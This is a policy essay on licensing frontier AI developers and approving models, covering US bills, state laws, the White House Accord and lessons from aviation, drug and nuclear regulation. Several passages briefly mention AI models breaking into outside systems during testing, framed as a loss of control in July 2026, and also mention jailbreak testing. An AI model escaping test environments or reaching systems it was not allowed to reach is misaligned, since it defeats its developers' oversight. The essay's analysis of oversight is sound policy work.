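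Jayapal modeled her proposal on national banks, but a federal agency grants bank charters today. A vote in Congress on each large AI company would be slower and far more political, and a lawmaker could hold up a charter for reasons unrelated to safety.

The charter's conditions govern the company's own organization to an unusual degree. The board would include a technical safety specialist, a union representative and a public-interest advocate, and an independent chief safety officer would report to it. Executives would certify the company's safety and compliance every quarter under penalty of perjury. This quarterly certification may matter more than the charter's renewal, which would come only every ten years. If Congress had chartered OpenAI at its founding in December 2015, the first renewal would have come in December 2025, three years after the release of ChatGPT.

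In addition to a charter covering the company's organization, Jayapal would require high-risk systems to be shown to be safe in isolated government facilities and to get federal approval before release.

The proposal also includes a good deal of economic policy. A company could own AI infrastructure or AI systems, but not both. Amazon, whose headquarters are in Jayapal's district, rents out data centers and develops its own Nova models, and would presumably have to choose. Separation would make the owner of a data center somewhat independent of the company whose model runs there, a bit like an airline is independent of Boeing. But licensing could not begin until the proposal had enough support to also reorganize the whole industry, regulate AI's effects on wages and tax certain uses of data.

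### Licensing the assessors instead

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) would regulate developers without licensing them. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on July 23, 2026. It would require the largest developers to hire a licensed outside assessor. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office sets out three tiers, each adding to the duties of the one before.

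| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties that the tier adds |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report with each new or substantially modified frontier model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large frontier developer | Over 36 months, more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Publish and follow a safety framework; register; pass through an independent audit every year; report catastrophic risks, including those from internal use |
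| Very large frontier developer | Over 36 months, more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Retain a licensed assessor with access to unredacted records at any time |

This is one of the hybrids that Ball and Ramakrishnan consider a sensible intermediate step, because a fact about a model brings a company under the rules and facts about the company determine how far those rules apply to it. A billion dollars over three years averages only about $333 million a year, a third of what their sample clause would require.

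But licensing the company might still leave a model like o1-mini unregulated. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) requires a large developer's safety framework to apply to each of its frontier models, defined as those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A small but capable model from a covered company could fall below that threshold.

The bill handles internal activity better. A developer must explain in its framework how it decides whether to use a model internally and how it protects the weights. Sharing a model with an outsider mainly for evaluation does not count as deployment, so the developer would not have to file the release report yet, but it would have to report incidents. OpenAI would probably have had to report the attack on Hugging Face as a "loss of control", which the bill does not define.

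The licensed assessors are called independent verification organizations, or IVOs. To get a license, an applicant would submit a plan to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The plan would describe the applicant's tests and methods, its staff's qualifications, and how it would keep its methods up to date. The Under Secretary would have to find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every part of the plan is adequate. The IVO would then judge whether the developer's governance and safeguards keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level. The bill defines risk as acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh it, so a very useful model could carry more risk than a less useful one.

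An IVO would lose its license if its methods became obsolete or it stopped being independent. It would also lose its license if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately safeguarded, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient fix that the developer failed to carry out. This gives the IVO a strong reason to examine models thoroughly and document everything. But only very large developers must hire an IVO, so it has few possible customers, and an IVO that depends on three or four clients may hesitate to annoy them. Apparently for this reason, the bill would require the Government Accountability Office to report every year on whether IVOs are still independent.

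The bill deals less well with developers that ignore their assessors. It provides fines of up to $1 million per violation per day and emergency orders for imminent catastrophic risk, but neither is quite the same as telling a company to fix a problem within a few months. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that has long promoted independent verification and welcomed the bill, wants the government to have more ways of making companies close known gaps before a catastrophe is imminent. A developer license would provide one, because the regulator could make closing the gap a condition of staying in business.

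The bill had not become law by early December 2026, and its future form was uncertain. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), Obernolte hoped in September for a November hearing and thought a package could be ready for a floor vote in December. Democrats then won both chambers in the November elections. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to her changes. Her version would add audits and disclosure for AI systems that help build their successors. H.R. 9925 expires with the current Congress in early January, so any later version will have to be introduced as a new bill.

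### What the states already require

Three states acted before Congress. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, uses the same figure of 10²⁶ operations and places heavier duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, including affiliates. These larger developers must publish and follow a safety framework, and all developers covered by the law must report critical safety incidents to the state. SB 53 does not require registration or an outside audit.

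New York's RAISE Act follows California's law closely but adds registration. Registration begins in November 2026 and the full act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to WXXI News and the legal-news site Mondaq (both 2026). Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring safety audits, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). California has since moved partway toward Illinois's approach, with laws from the fall of 2026 that set up a process for validating AI auditors.

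None of these state laws requires a license, but a licensing system could partly build on them because it would need the same list of companies and the same evidence.

How long they keep doing it depends on Congress. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, outside verification and incident reporting. Trahan's office says it targets all three state laws. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, which works on AI auditing, praised the bill in a statement carried by Capitol Releases but asked that state laws stay in force until their federal replacements are ready. This concern is reasonable because a large developer would have a year to publish its framework and arrange its first audit. On November 19 Trahan released an outline that would let stricter state laws survive, according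 to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), though she had not yet released the full text.

### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement. Crowell & Moring describes four layers of control. The company monitors its models during training and deployment, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an external auditor also checks it, and an independent committee of the board oversees the other three layers.

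Before granting a developer license, a regulator would look for much the same steps as those in the Accord. The Accord covers the failure behind the July break-ins, since its controls are meant to keep models from hacking or from reaching technical systems unintentionally. But signatories don't need a license to develop frontier models, so a signatory that ignores the Accord can't lose one. The Accord says only that turning the steps into law may make sense "over time".

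The signatories did accept some dates. The White House announced milestones after members of the administration's AI task force met SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic on December 3 (CNA, 2026). By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place. By January 31, 2027, the companies are to have minimum internal standards, and they "will aim" to have a board committee meet to review compliance.

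This is much quicker than legislation. The FRONTIER Act would give the Under Secretary 180 days just to write the rules for safety frameworks. But the speed has produced an odd sequence, in which a company can hire its auditor a month before it has the minimum standards that the auditor will presumably want to check. The Accord also applies to only six companies, so a seventh that reached the frontier in February would have no obligations under it.

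### Split companies, small developers and incumbents

A company could try to avoid a spending trigger by splitting itself up. A laboratory that spends $1.2 billion, for example, could become three laboratories with the same owners that spend $400 million each. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators have long dealt with this problem. Labor law can treat several firms as one integrated enterprise, for example, and banking law looks at who controls whom. They add that so few companies work at the frontier that a sudden split would be obvious.

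The FRONTIER Act adopts this answer by adding up the revenue and spending of affiliates, however their accountants classify them. But the text introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives defines an affiliate only by control "through an intermediary". Read literally, this definition excludes a parent that owns its subsidiary directly. This looks like a drafting error, and a frontier company's lawyers would probably find it.

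Revenue thresholds leave a wider gap, which a company can fall into without trying to evade the rules. To count as a large developer under the bill, a company must meet the spending threshold and have more than $50 million in revenue. A well-funded laboratory could spend $3 billion on a model, sell nothing, use the model only for its own research, and stay in the lowest tier. California's $500 million revenue test would miss it too. Ball and Ramakrishnan's clause would catch it because it counts only spending, which seems clearly better for a license meant to cover internal use.

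Small developers pose a harder problem. As methods improve and hardware gets cheaper, a company well behind the frontier may be able to build a model that helps somebody make a biological weapon. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that their approach may then be inadequate. They think it would still be needed, because the largest developers would continue to create the newest risks. A second company-based regime might work if the dangerous models behind the frontier came from a manageable number of firms. If there were too many sources, the remaining choices would be to restrict who may possess or use powerful models, which Ball and Ramakrishnan fear would threaten personal liberty, or to spend heavily on protecting critical infrastructure.

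A developer license with a high threshold covers the first company to reach a dangerous ability, and perhaps the next few, but not the many that follow. It still has value if society uses the time before those companies catch up to prepare. A regulator would at least want the power to lower the threshold when that time ran out, but under the FRONTIER Act the Under Secretary must review the thresholds every two years and may only raise them. Covering a smaller developer would take an act of Congress.

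A high threshold does help with the other common complaint, that licensing protects the companies that already have licenses. Anderljung and colleagues worried about this in 2023, and OpenAI's and Microsoft's calls for licensing added to the concern. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that a high enough threshold would exempt startups. If compliance cost $30 million a year, it would take 3 percent of a $1 billion research budget, which a large company could survive, but it could put a company with a $40 million budget out of business. Obernolte defends his bill on similar grounds, saying in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* that it focuses on the largest developers.

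*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, argued on a December panel that inconsistent state laws burden small businesses most. That may well be true of AI products in general, and his examples included conflicting rules on age verification. But it is a weak argument against SB 53's heavier duties, which don't apply to companies with less than $500 million in revenue.

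But the reply about thresholds works better for reporting duties than for a license. A challenger that grew past $1 billion in spending would have to stop and apply just as it became a serious rival to companies that already held licenses. The review could delay it by six months even if the regulator were fair, and an unfair regulator could put it out of business. A legislature could reduce the damage by letting companies apply well before they reach the threshold and by setting a deadline for the decision. Jayapal's charter doesn't exempt small companies, and the framework sets no deadline for Congress. The charter relies instead on breaking up the incumbents to keep the market open.

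The problem remains even without a license. The Accord's six signatories are to meet regularly to set standards, and Crowell & Moring warn that this may raise antitrust concerns of its own. Plaintiffs have already sued AI companies for allegedly coordinating to slow development. A public agency that wrote the standards would have to hear from companies that hadn't signed the Accord.

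## How well regulators can judge an organization

A regulator that licenses a developer must predict how the company will handle models it has not built yet, relying mostly on documents the company wrote. Brundage and co-authors from more than two dozen organizations (2026) warn that outsiders cannot reliably check what the leading AI developers claim about their own safety and security. Regulators in aviation, medicine and nuclear power have faced the same difficulty for decades, with mixed results.

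### What a safety management system contains

Transport regulators usually ask a company for a safety management system. *A Systematic Review of the Effectiveness of Safety Management Systems* (Thomas, 2012), written for the Australian Transport Safety Bureau, traces the idea to Britain's Robens Committee in the 1970s. The committee thought that managers should take responsibility for the risks of their own business instead of waiting for an inspector to tell them which safety equipment to buy. Disasters such as the Piper Alpha oil-platform fire of 1988 spread the idea, and regulators assembled their requirements from practices that seemed sensible. Australian regulators came to require 15 components from airlines and 29 from railways. The railway components include fatigue, procurement, and drugs and alcohol.

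Australia's aviation regulator sorts its 15 components into four parts. The right-hand column shows how an inspector might test each part at an AI company.

| Part | What the company writes down | What an inspector could test |
|---|---|---|
| Safety policy, objectives and planning | Who answers for safety and who can stop work | Ask when somebody last stopped a training run, and who objected |
| Safety risk management | How staff find hazards and reduce risks | Pick one hazardous test and compare its approved network settings with the real ones |
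| Safety assurance | How the company checks that its controls work | Plant a harmless fault and time how long staff take to notice it |
| Safety training and promotion | What staff learn and how they raise concerns | Interview junior engineers without their managers |

AI companies already have documents of this kind. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has sections on identifying risks, deciding which ones are acceptable, responding to incidents, assigning responsibility and changing the framework itself. But any company can now put together a respectable framework quickly. METR (2025) published a free example with sample language and blank sections to fill in, based partly on the European Union's code of practice and California's SB 53. METR said that it didn't consider the example state of the art or think that it would reduce risks to an acceptable level. A witness at a Canadian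 parliamentary hearing on rail safety, recorded by openparliament.ca, said that two companies can look the same on paper and that the maturity of their culture decides whether the system works.

Inspectors at American nuclear plants start from small failures and work back to the organization. *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance* (Morrow, Koves and Barnes, 2014) describes the method as it stood in the early 2010s. If a worker does a maintenance job without an approved work order, the inspector records the lapse and may also attribute it to a wider cause, such as poor control of work across the plant. When inspectors attribute four or more findings to the same cause within 12 months, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) considers whether the plant is doing enough about it. A plant with worsening results moves through five levels of oversight, and the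 NRC can eventually order it to shut down.

The method depends on regulators regularly learning of small failures. In 2010 inspectors traced an average of nearly 12 findings per site to wider causes. An AI regulator would need similar evidence, so it would want companies to report minor lapses too, such as a test environment with an open internet connection that no model used. SB 53's requirement to report critical incidents would not cover most of these lapses.

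Computer security is probably the easiest part of an AI company to inspect. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) lists 262 controls for protecting a model's weights against organized criminals and insiders, and its researchers think a company could implement them within six to 12 months. An inspector can quickly check whether a former employee's password still works, but it is much harder to find out whether a chief executive would delay a launch when a rival is about to launch first.

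### The FDA's trial with software companies

The closest thing to a trial of developer licensing for software was the Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) pilot, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) launched in July 2017. The pilot explored whether the FDA could vet the companies that make medical software and then review their individual products more lightly. Developers update such software constantly, while the legal framework for medical devices dates from 1976. The FDA chose nine participants: Apple, Fitbit, Johnson & Johnson, Pear Therapeutics, Phosphorus, Roche, Samsung, Tidepool and Verily. FDA's *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022) explains that an agency needs approval from the White House budget office to collect the same information from ten or more organizations.

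FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Pre-Cert Pilot Ends. Will there be a Sequel?* describes a design in which the FDA would first assess the company's organization. The agency would next decide whether a particular product needed review before sale, do a shortened review if so, and then track how the product performed in real use. A trusted company might therefore have been able to sell a low-risk product that no official had examined.

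FDA staff ran two sets of tests to see whether the appraisal could replace part of the usual paperwork. In the first, they re-reviewed products using a summary of the company's appraisal in place of some of the software documents. Short, general summaries raised more questions than they answered, especially for reviewers who had not seen an appraisal. Reviewers could work with a bare statement that the company had passed, if they weren't expected to check the basis for it, or with a full report they could study in detail. In the second, companies volunteered new products, and the FDA planned to compare its ordinary decision on each with one based on a mock Pre-Cert file, but it found few suitable products.

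The FDA collected 250 performance indicators and metrics from the companies, a public workshop, written comments and published research. It sorted them into nine categories, including complaints, defects, security and rollbacks (returns to an earlier version after a bad update). It learned more from measures of how well a company's processes worked over time than from the written procedures. In the most mature companies, staff changed a product in response to their metrics. But each company measured things differently, so the FDA struggled to combine the results. It had also begun its appraisals without fixed criteria, to avoid settling the design too early, and the appraisal results were too vague to support a decision.

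Numbers like these can also mislead. A company with many rollbacks may be releasing bad updates, or it may be unusually quick to admit mistakes. If its license depended on having few rollbacks, its engineers would have a reason to leave a bad update in place.

The FDA concluded that appraising a company could not replace product-specific reviews of clinical performance and cybersecurity for all moderate-risk devices. It could not yet say for which low-risk devices an appraisal alone would be enough. But it thought evidence about shared development processes could be used for many products at once, so each product's review could be shorter and focus on what is specific to it. For AI, this suggests a developer license that covers common procedures, and testing each model separately for dangerous abilities.

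The legal trouble came from a mismatch between what the FDA wanted to trust and what the law let it regulate. It ran the pilot through a procedure for classifying new types of device. If it had written special rules for one participant's product, those rules would have applied to every equivalent device, including those from companies it had never appraised. Nor could it make participants hand over information that existing law didn't already require. The FDA ended the pilot in September 2022 and said that it would need legislation to go further. At least one expert had warned it of this near the start and felt vindicated, according to RAPS's *FDA acknowledges shortcomings of Pre-Cert pilot in report*. (Congress has since let the FDA approve some future changes in advance, but that approval belongs to a device, not to a company.)

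The most important question is whether companies with better appraisals make safer products, and the FDA never tested this in the pilot. It assumed that good processes lead to safe software. That may be true, but a regulator should have some evidence for it before using it to justify dropping product reviews.

Companies can also change faster than regulators reappraise them. Google bought Fitbit in January 2021, during the pilot, and Pear Therapeutics filed for bankruptcy in April 2023, seven months after the pilot ended. A precertification program would have needed a rule for both events, much like the NRC's rule on transfers of control.

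### Two licenses for one vaccine

An older FDA precedent is the licensing of vaccines, serums and blood products. For much of the twentieth century, an American manufacturer of these needed an establishment license for its premises and a product license for each product. Congress passed the original licensing law in 1902, after 13 children in St. Louis died from diphtheria antitoxin contaminated with tetanus. Chemists of the time could not fully analyze the antitoxin, which was made from horses' blood, so officials judging its safety also had to inspect the stables and laboratories.

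By the 1990s, laboratories could characterize many biotechnology products much more precisely, and manufacturers complained about preparing two overlapping applications. The FDA dropped the establishment license for certain well-understood biotechnology products in 1996. The following year Congress replaced the two licenses with a single biologics license. The FDA still inspects the factory, but as part of its decision about the product.

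A frontier model today is closer to the antitoxin of 1902 than to a modern biotechnology drug. Evaluators can test it for the abilities they think of, but they can't list everything it will do, so evidence about how the company built and guarded it matters more. The history also suggests that a government might relax a developer license once tests of the model itself become good enough to rely on.

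But merging the licenses would be a mistake for now, because an AI model can do harm while its developer is still testing it, as in the break-ins of July 2026. The FDA can wait for an application to sell a vaccine because a badly made one does little harm until somebody injects it.

### Whether better-managed companies have fewer accidents

Thomas searched seven databases for evidence on whether safety management systems work. Of the 2,009 articles he found, only 37 measured an effect on safety and met his other criteria. Only one of the 37 was a randomized trial, and it did not measure safety outcomes. Many of the others relied on managers or workers to rate their own company, so an optimistic respondent could overrate both its safety system and its safety record.

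Of the 19 studies that used objective measures, 15 looked at ordinary workplace injuries, and most of those found benefits. Two, in manufacturing and the chemical industry, found significantly lower accident rates at companies with a certified system, although companies that get certified may have been more careful to begin with. Findings also differed on which components mattered.

The other four objective studies covered rare, severe accidents, which are the better comparison for frontier AI. (Thomas's summary counts 14 studies of such accidents, with and without objective measures, but a table in the same review counts 17.) European researchers found that scores on a standard safety audit predicted neither injuries nor leaks of dangerous material. An American study found no real relationship between everyday safety and catastrophic accidents. But in the British offshore oil industry, accident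 rates were lower where management was more committed to safety.

Thomas still concludes that these systems appear to reduce accidents in high-risk industries. He points out that nobody ran a randomized trial of parachutes either, and that some measures, such as investigating accidents, make sense without such evidence. This argument is fair for investigating accidents but less convincing for a 29-part system, and Thomas worries that companies may spread their effort too thinly as the list of parts grows.

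Later experience has not settled the question. The ATSB opened its *Safety study into the limitations in the application of safety management systems* after several aviation investigations found significant problems in how operators used these systems. It had not published results by June 2026.

Nuclear power offers better data on a related question, whether a plant's safety culture (its staff's shared beliefs and habits about safety) is correlated with its performance. An earlier research review by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had found more evidence of a link at chemical plants than at nuclear ones. Morrow and Barnes of the NRC and Koves of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), an industry body, then surveyed staff at 63 American nuclear sites in 2010, or 97 percent of those operating. In the 2,876 responses they analyzed, workers rated statements about their plant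 on a seven-point scale. The researchers compared each site's average rating with its performance that year and the next.

Sites with better culture scores tended to perform better. The correlation between the overall score and unplanned reactor shutdowns was -0.37 in the same year and -0.27 a year later, where -1 would mean a perfect match between better culture and fewer shutdowns. Most of the significant correlations for the overall score were between -0.26 and -0.45, so culture accounted for 7 to 21 percent of the variation between sites. The rate of ordinary industrial accidents was the only measure with no significant correlation with the overall score in either year.

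A correlation of -0.37 gives a regulator limited help in comparing plants. If culture scores and shutdowns both followed a bell curve, a regulator who picked two plants at random and predicted fewer shutdowns at the one with the better score would be right about 62 percent of the time, against 50 percent by guessing. Several of the other measures were judgments by NRC inspectors, who may have noticed the same atmosphere as the staff. Morrow and colleagues caution that one survey cannot show that culture caused the results.

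Some questions were more informative than others. Nearly everyone agreed that they were personally responsible for safety, with an average of 6.54 out of 7, and these answers were a poor guide to how the plant performed. Sites that scored low on questions about whether colleagues noticed and reported problems had more complaints to the NRC in both years.

After a disaster, investigators often find a weak safety culture, as the National Academies' *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2014) did in Japan, but hindsight makes the weakness easier to see. The NRC's 2011 policy statement expects a positive safety culture but does not require one, which Lochbaum (2014) objects to in *NRC and Safety Culture*. The NRC's caution seems reasonable, since it could hardly revoke a license based on a survey that performs only slightly better than chance. A poor score would, however, be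 a good reason to send more inspectors.

An AI regulator would have even less data. With only six companies to compare, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.81 to pass the usual test of statistical significance. No regulator could check within a few years whether its chosen indicators predict accidents at frontier AI companies, so it would have to borrow indicators from other industries and hope that they apply to AI.

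### What Boeing's record concealed

*Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside testing of the most capable AI models. Amodei cited the FAA as an example to follow, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. But the FAA lets manufacturers do much of the checking of their own aircraft. Under its Organization Designation Authorization program, Boeing employees can approve parts of a design on the FAA's behalf. Around the time of the 737 MAX, about 1,500 Boeing employees had this role, overseen by an FAA office with a few dozen staff.

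The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. Late in development, Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds and let it move the horizontal tail about four times as far as first planned. The software still relied on readings from a single sensor. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty readings set it off on two airliners, and both crashed, killing 346 people.

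In 2019, an international panel that reviewed the certification concluded that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess Boeing's work independently. In 2021, to resolve a criminal charge, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for pilot training about the extended version of MCAS.

The FAA had reason to trust Boeing, which had built airliners for decades and had a long record to judge. But that record was little help in judging one late change, and the people who understood the change worked for Boeing. Boeing had an internal warning in 2016, when it surveyed the employees who acted for the FAA and 39 percent reported possible undue pressure. A House committee disclosed the result in 2020. An AI regulator should probably ask for a company's internal staff surveys before commissioning its own.

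A frontier developer could easily repeat the MCAS mistake. Its staff might test a model, describe it to the regulator, and then give it new tools or more freedom to act in the last weeks before launch. If the developer license lets the company decide which changes are minor, the regulator will learn of this one only if someone at the company thinks it worth mentioning.

Boeing adopted a safety management system after the crashes, and Congress ordered an expert panel to examine Boeing's safety culture. The panel reported in February 2024 that Boeing's written procedures followed the international and FAA frameworks, but not all employees understood their part in them. It also found a disconnect between senior managers and everyone else on safety culture.

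About seven weeks before that report, a panel covering an unused exit blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX 9 over Oregon. Nobody died. The National Transportation Safety Board found that four bolts were missing. Workers at Boeing's factory had opened the panel so others could repair rivets, and closed it without putting the bolts back. They had not created the removal record that should have led to an inspection, so an auditor reading that aircraft's records would have seen no sign that anyone had touched the panel.

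The FAA then sent inspectors to look at the work itself. The New York Times reported in March 2024 that Boeing failed 33 of 89 product audits. The equivalent at an AI company would be to log into the test environment and try to reach the internet from it.

### Inspectors who stay on site

An inspector who visits once a year sees a company on its best behavior. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has therefore stationed its own employees at nuclear plants as resident inspectors since the late 1970s, usually two to a site. They can go almost anywhere in the plant without delay, and federal rules forbid the plant's staff to warn one another that an inspector is coming. The NRC normally moves them after no more than seven years so that they don't grow too close to the people they inspect.

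Even resident inspectors can miss serious problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten a hole the size of a pineapple in the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold back the pressure. Resident inspectors had worked at the plant while the hole grew, and the Government Accountability Office later found that the NRC had regarded the operator as a good performer. The NRC then changed its oversight to help inspectors detect a weak safety culture, according to its *Safety Culture and Nuclear Reactors*.

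A resident inspector at an AI company would spend more time reading logs, watching tests and sitting in on launch decisions than walking around. Some of the faulty tests that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 dated back to April, so an inspector would have had about three months to notice them. But the inspector would have needed to understand the network settings better than the people who misconfigured them, and a government salary may not attract many people with that expertise.

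Another source of expertise is the industry's own staff, which INPO draws on. Nuclear companies founded it after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, and it sends experienced people from one company to inspect another. In the Los Angeles Times, David Victor, a professor of public policy who sits on INPO's advisory board, recommends this approach for AI. He argues that reviewers who don't know what they are looking at can be worse than none. In his view, INPO works because it concentrates on learning about risks and leaves punishment to the government. He credits it with making the industry safer and more profitable, but the NRC tightened its own oversight over the same decades, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement is due to INPO.

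Nuclear companies had unusual reasons to cooperate. An accident at one plant would turn the public against all of them, and most sold electricity in their own territories, so visitors from other utilities were not competing for their customers. AI companies share the first reason but compete fiercely. Victor concedes that few of them will want to lend out key employees or expose their secrets, and suggests hiring engineers who worry about AI safety and paying them well enough to stay. He also thinks companies regulate themselves partly because they fear the government will otherwise do it. INPO could rely on the NRC to pose that threat, but Victor doubts that Washington can still make it credible, which is a serious weakness in his proposal.

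Amodei made a related proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published on September 12, 2026. He wanted AI companies to accept embedded evaluators, outsiders who would work inside the company and check that it understood its risks. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for other companies, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, the news agency ANI reported. Victor compares the evaluators' function to INPO's but thinks they would lack the necessary independence.

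Embedding evaluators in the company would help catch failures that don't appear in paperwork. Someone who works in the building can hear that a test was rushed, or that an engineer raised an objection and then dropped it. If the arrangement is voluntary, however, the company can end it, and an evaluator who knows this may object only to the largest problems. The Davis-Besse case suggests that evaluators may also come to share the company's favorable view of itself.

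In June, Anthropic proposed a policy framework that would give outside evaluators access to important information, let them say publicly whether they agreed with the company's conclusions, and set up funding that avoids conflicts of interest, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic wants tougher AI rules, new safety framework seeks stronger government oversight*. In October, Senator Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, proposed requiring developers to give qualified testers and auditors the access they need, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*.

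A developer license could require the company to give evaluators access. The regulator would choose the evaluators and pay them from fees on the companies, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers most of its budget from the plants and other businesses it regulates. It could rotate evaluators between laboratories every year or two, which would limit friendships with staff but spread trade secrets, so the companies would insist on strict confidentiality. The regulator would also need a rule about where evaluators may work next, because someone who hopes for a job at a laboratory has a reason not to delay its launch.

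## Approving each model before release

Under model approval, a government decides whether each model is safe enough to release. No American law requires such approval, but in the summer of 2026 Anthropic withdrew two models after a government directive, and OpenAI held back a third at the government's request.

### How an approval would work

A trigger is the criterion that determines which models need approval. Compute is convenient because a company knows roughly how much it will use before training starts, so it can apply for approval in time. A trigger based on dangerous abilities would identify the right models more often, but a company can't test a model that doesn't exist yet. A law that requires permission to train therefore has to rely on compute, spending or a forecast of the model's abilities, but regulators can use test results if the law requires permission only for release.

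The application has to identify the model exactly, which a checksum of the weights would do. The regulator also needs to know which tools and instructions will come with the model. The company would add its own test results and describe the training, intended uses and safeguards. It would also have to give the regulator's testers access to the model, preferably including a version with the safeguards removed, so that they can see what the model can do when it doesn't refuse.

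Testers might check whether the model can find a software flaw and write a program that exploits it. They would also try to use prompts to get around the model's safeguards, known as jailbreaking, and check whether it follows its instructions when it works alone for hours.

Someone then has to interpret the results, for example by judging whether a model that answers 40 percent of the questions on a virology exam correctly knows enough to help an amateur make a virus. Regulators in several dangerous industries ask for this reasoning in a safety case, a written, structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, with evidence for each step. An AI developer could argue that its model lacks a dangerous ability, or that safeguards keep users from reaching it. The regulator would look for the weakest step. For example, an argument that depends on the model refusing requests would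 not work for an open-weight release, because people with the weights can train the refusals away.

The regulator can approve the model, refuse it or ask for more tests. The law must also set out what happens if the regulator does nothing. Under American drug law, a company may start testing a new drug on people 30 days after it applies unless the FDA objects, but it may not sell the drug until the FDA approves it. An underfunded regulator lets dangerous products through if approval is automatic after a deadline, and holds up safe ones if companies must wait for its decision.

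An approval would normally come with conditions, such as keeping certain safeguards on, monitoring for misuse and reporting incidents. It would also need a rule for handling changes to the model, since the developer will probably want to make some within weeks.

### Permission to train, publish or offer access

A regulator deciding whether to approve training has no model to examine yet. It would have to judge the developer's plan, the security of the data center and predictions from smaller models, which is close to what it would examine for a developer license. It could also require the developer to pause partway through training and test the unfinished model. Approval to train relies on the weakest evidence, but it is the only approval that comes early enough to prevent theft of the finished weights or harm during internal use.

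Approval to publish a model's weights has to remain justified for every later use of the model, because the developer can't recall the copies. The regulator should therefore ask what the model could do if a capable person removed its refusals, fine-tuned it on specialist data and gave it the best available tools. This is a demanding test, and a year after the hearing testers will have better tools than were available at the time.

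A regulator that approves access to a model through an API can rely on safeguards that the developer controls. If a new jailbreak spreads, the developer can block it or take the model offline. The regulator can therefore accept a more capable model behind an API than it would allow anyone to download, and it could limit access to a small group of users at first. It might approve a model for API access but refuse to let the developer publish its weights, based on the same test results.

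### Borrowing from drug regulation

Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell examined the comparison between AI and drug regulation in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). Carpenter is a Harvard political scientist who wrote a history of the FDA's power over drugs. The paper describes approval regulation as a required minimum of experiments combined with a government license that depends at least partly on the results. The license would be a formality without the experiments, and a company that didn't need a license could sell its product even after alarming results.

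Carpenter and Ezell think a simple copy of drug regulation would suit frontier AI badly. They point out that the product is hard to define. A pill has a fixed formula, while a model behaves differently with different tools and its developer keeps changing it. One company may also train the model, another add tools and a third run the result.

They also see deep uncertainty about the harms. A drug company can count side effects in a trial and estimate how often they will occur among patients, but nobody can do that for a kind of disaster that has never happened. AI can also harm people who don't use it. A drug trial with 200 volunteers limits the damage to about 200 people, because a bad drug mostly hurts those who take it, but a trial of a model with 200 users could harm many more if one of them used it to attack a hospital.

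They don't rule out approval, because they think better testing methods and experience with other AI rules could overcome some of these difficulties.

Cole Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) is more hopeful and proposes a specific design. Only the largest AI projects would need approval, once before large-scale training and again before deployment, and monitoring would follow. Salvador lists five obstacles: companies might deploy a model without permission, and regulators would have to define when a model is ready, run reliable experiments on it, screen out harmless models early and keep the paperwork down.

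The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. The problems Salvador raises with defining readiness and running reliable experiments are much the same as the uncertainty that worries Carpenter and Ezell. Requiring approval before training, as Salvador proposes, does help with harm that occurs before release. Screening out harmless models is hard, however. A compute threshold is the easiest way to do it, but it would have exempted o1-mini from review.

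### A bill that requires tests but no pass

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, whose 2023 framework had called for licensing, introduced a narrower bill on September 29, 2025. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* covers AI systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Their developers would have to join a Department of Energy testing program and hand over materials on request, possibly including code, training data and weights. Nobody could deploy a covered system without meeting these duties. Violating either the duties or the deployment ban would carry a fine of at least $1 million a day.

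The bill resembles model approval in that the department would test the system for problems such as loss of control or use as a weapon, and give the developer a formal report. But the department would not decide whether to approve or refuse the system. In Carpenter and Ezell's terms, the bill includes the experiments but not the license. A developer that cooperated fully could still release its system after a terrible report.

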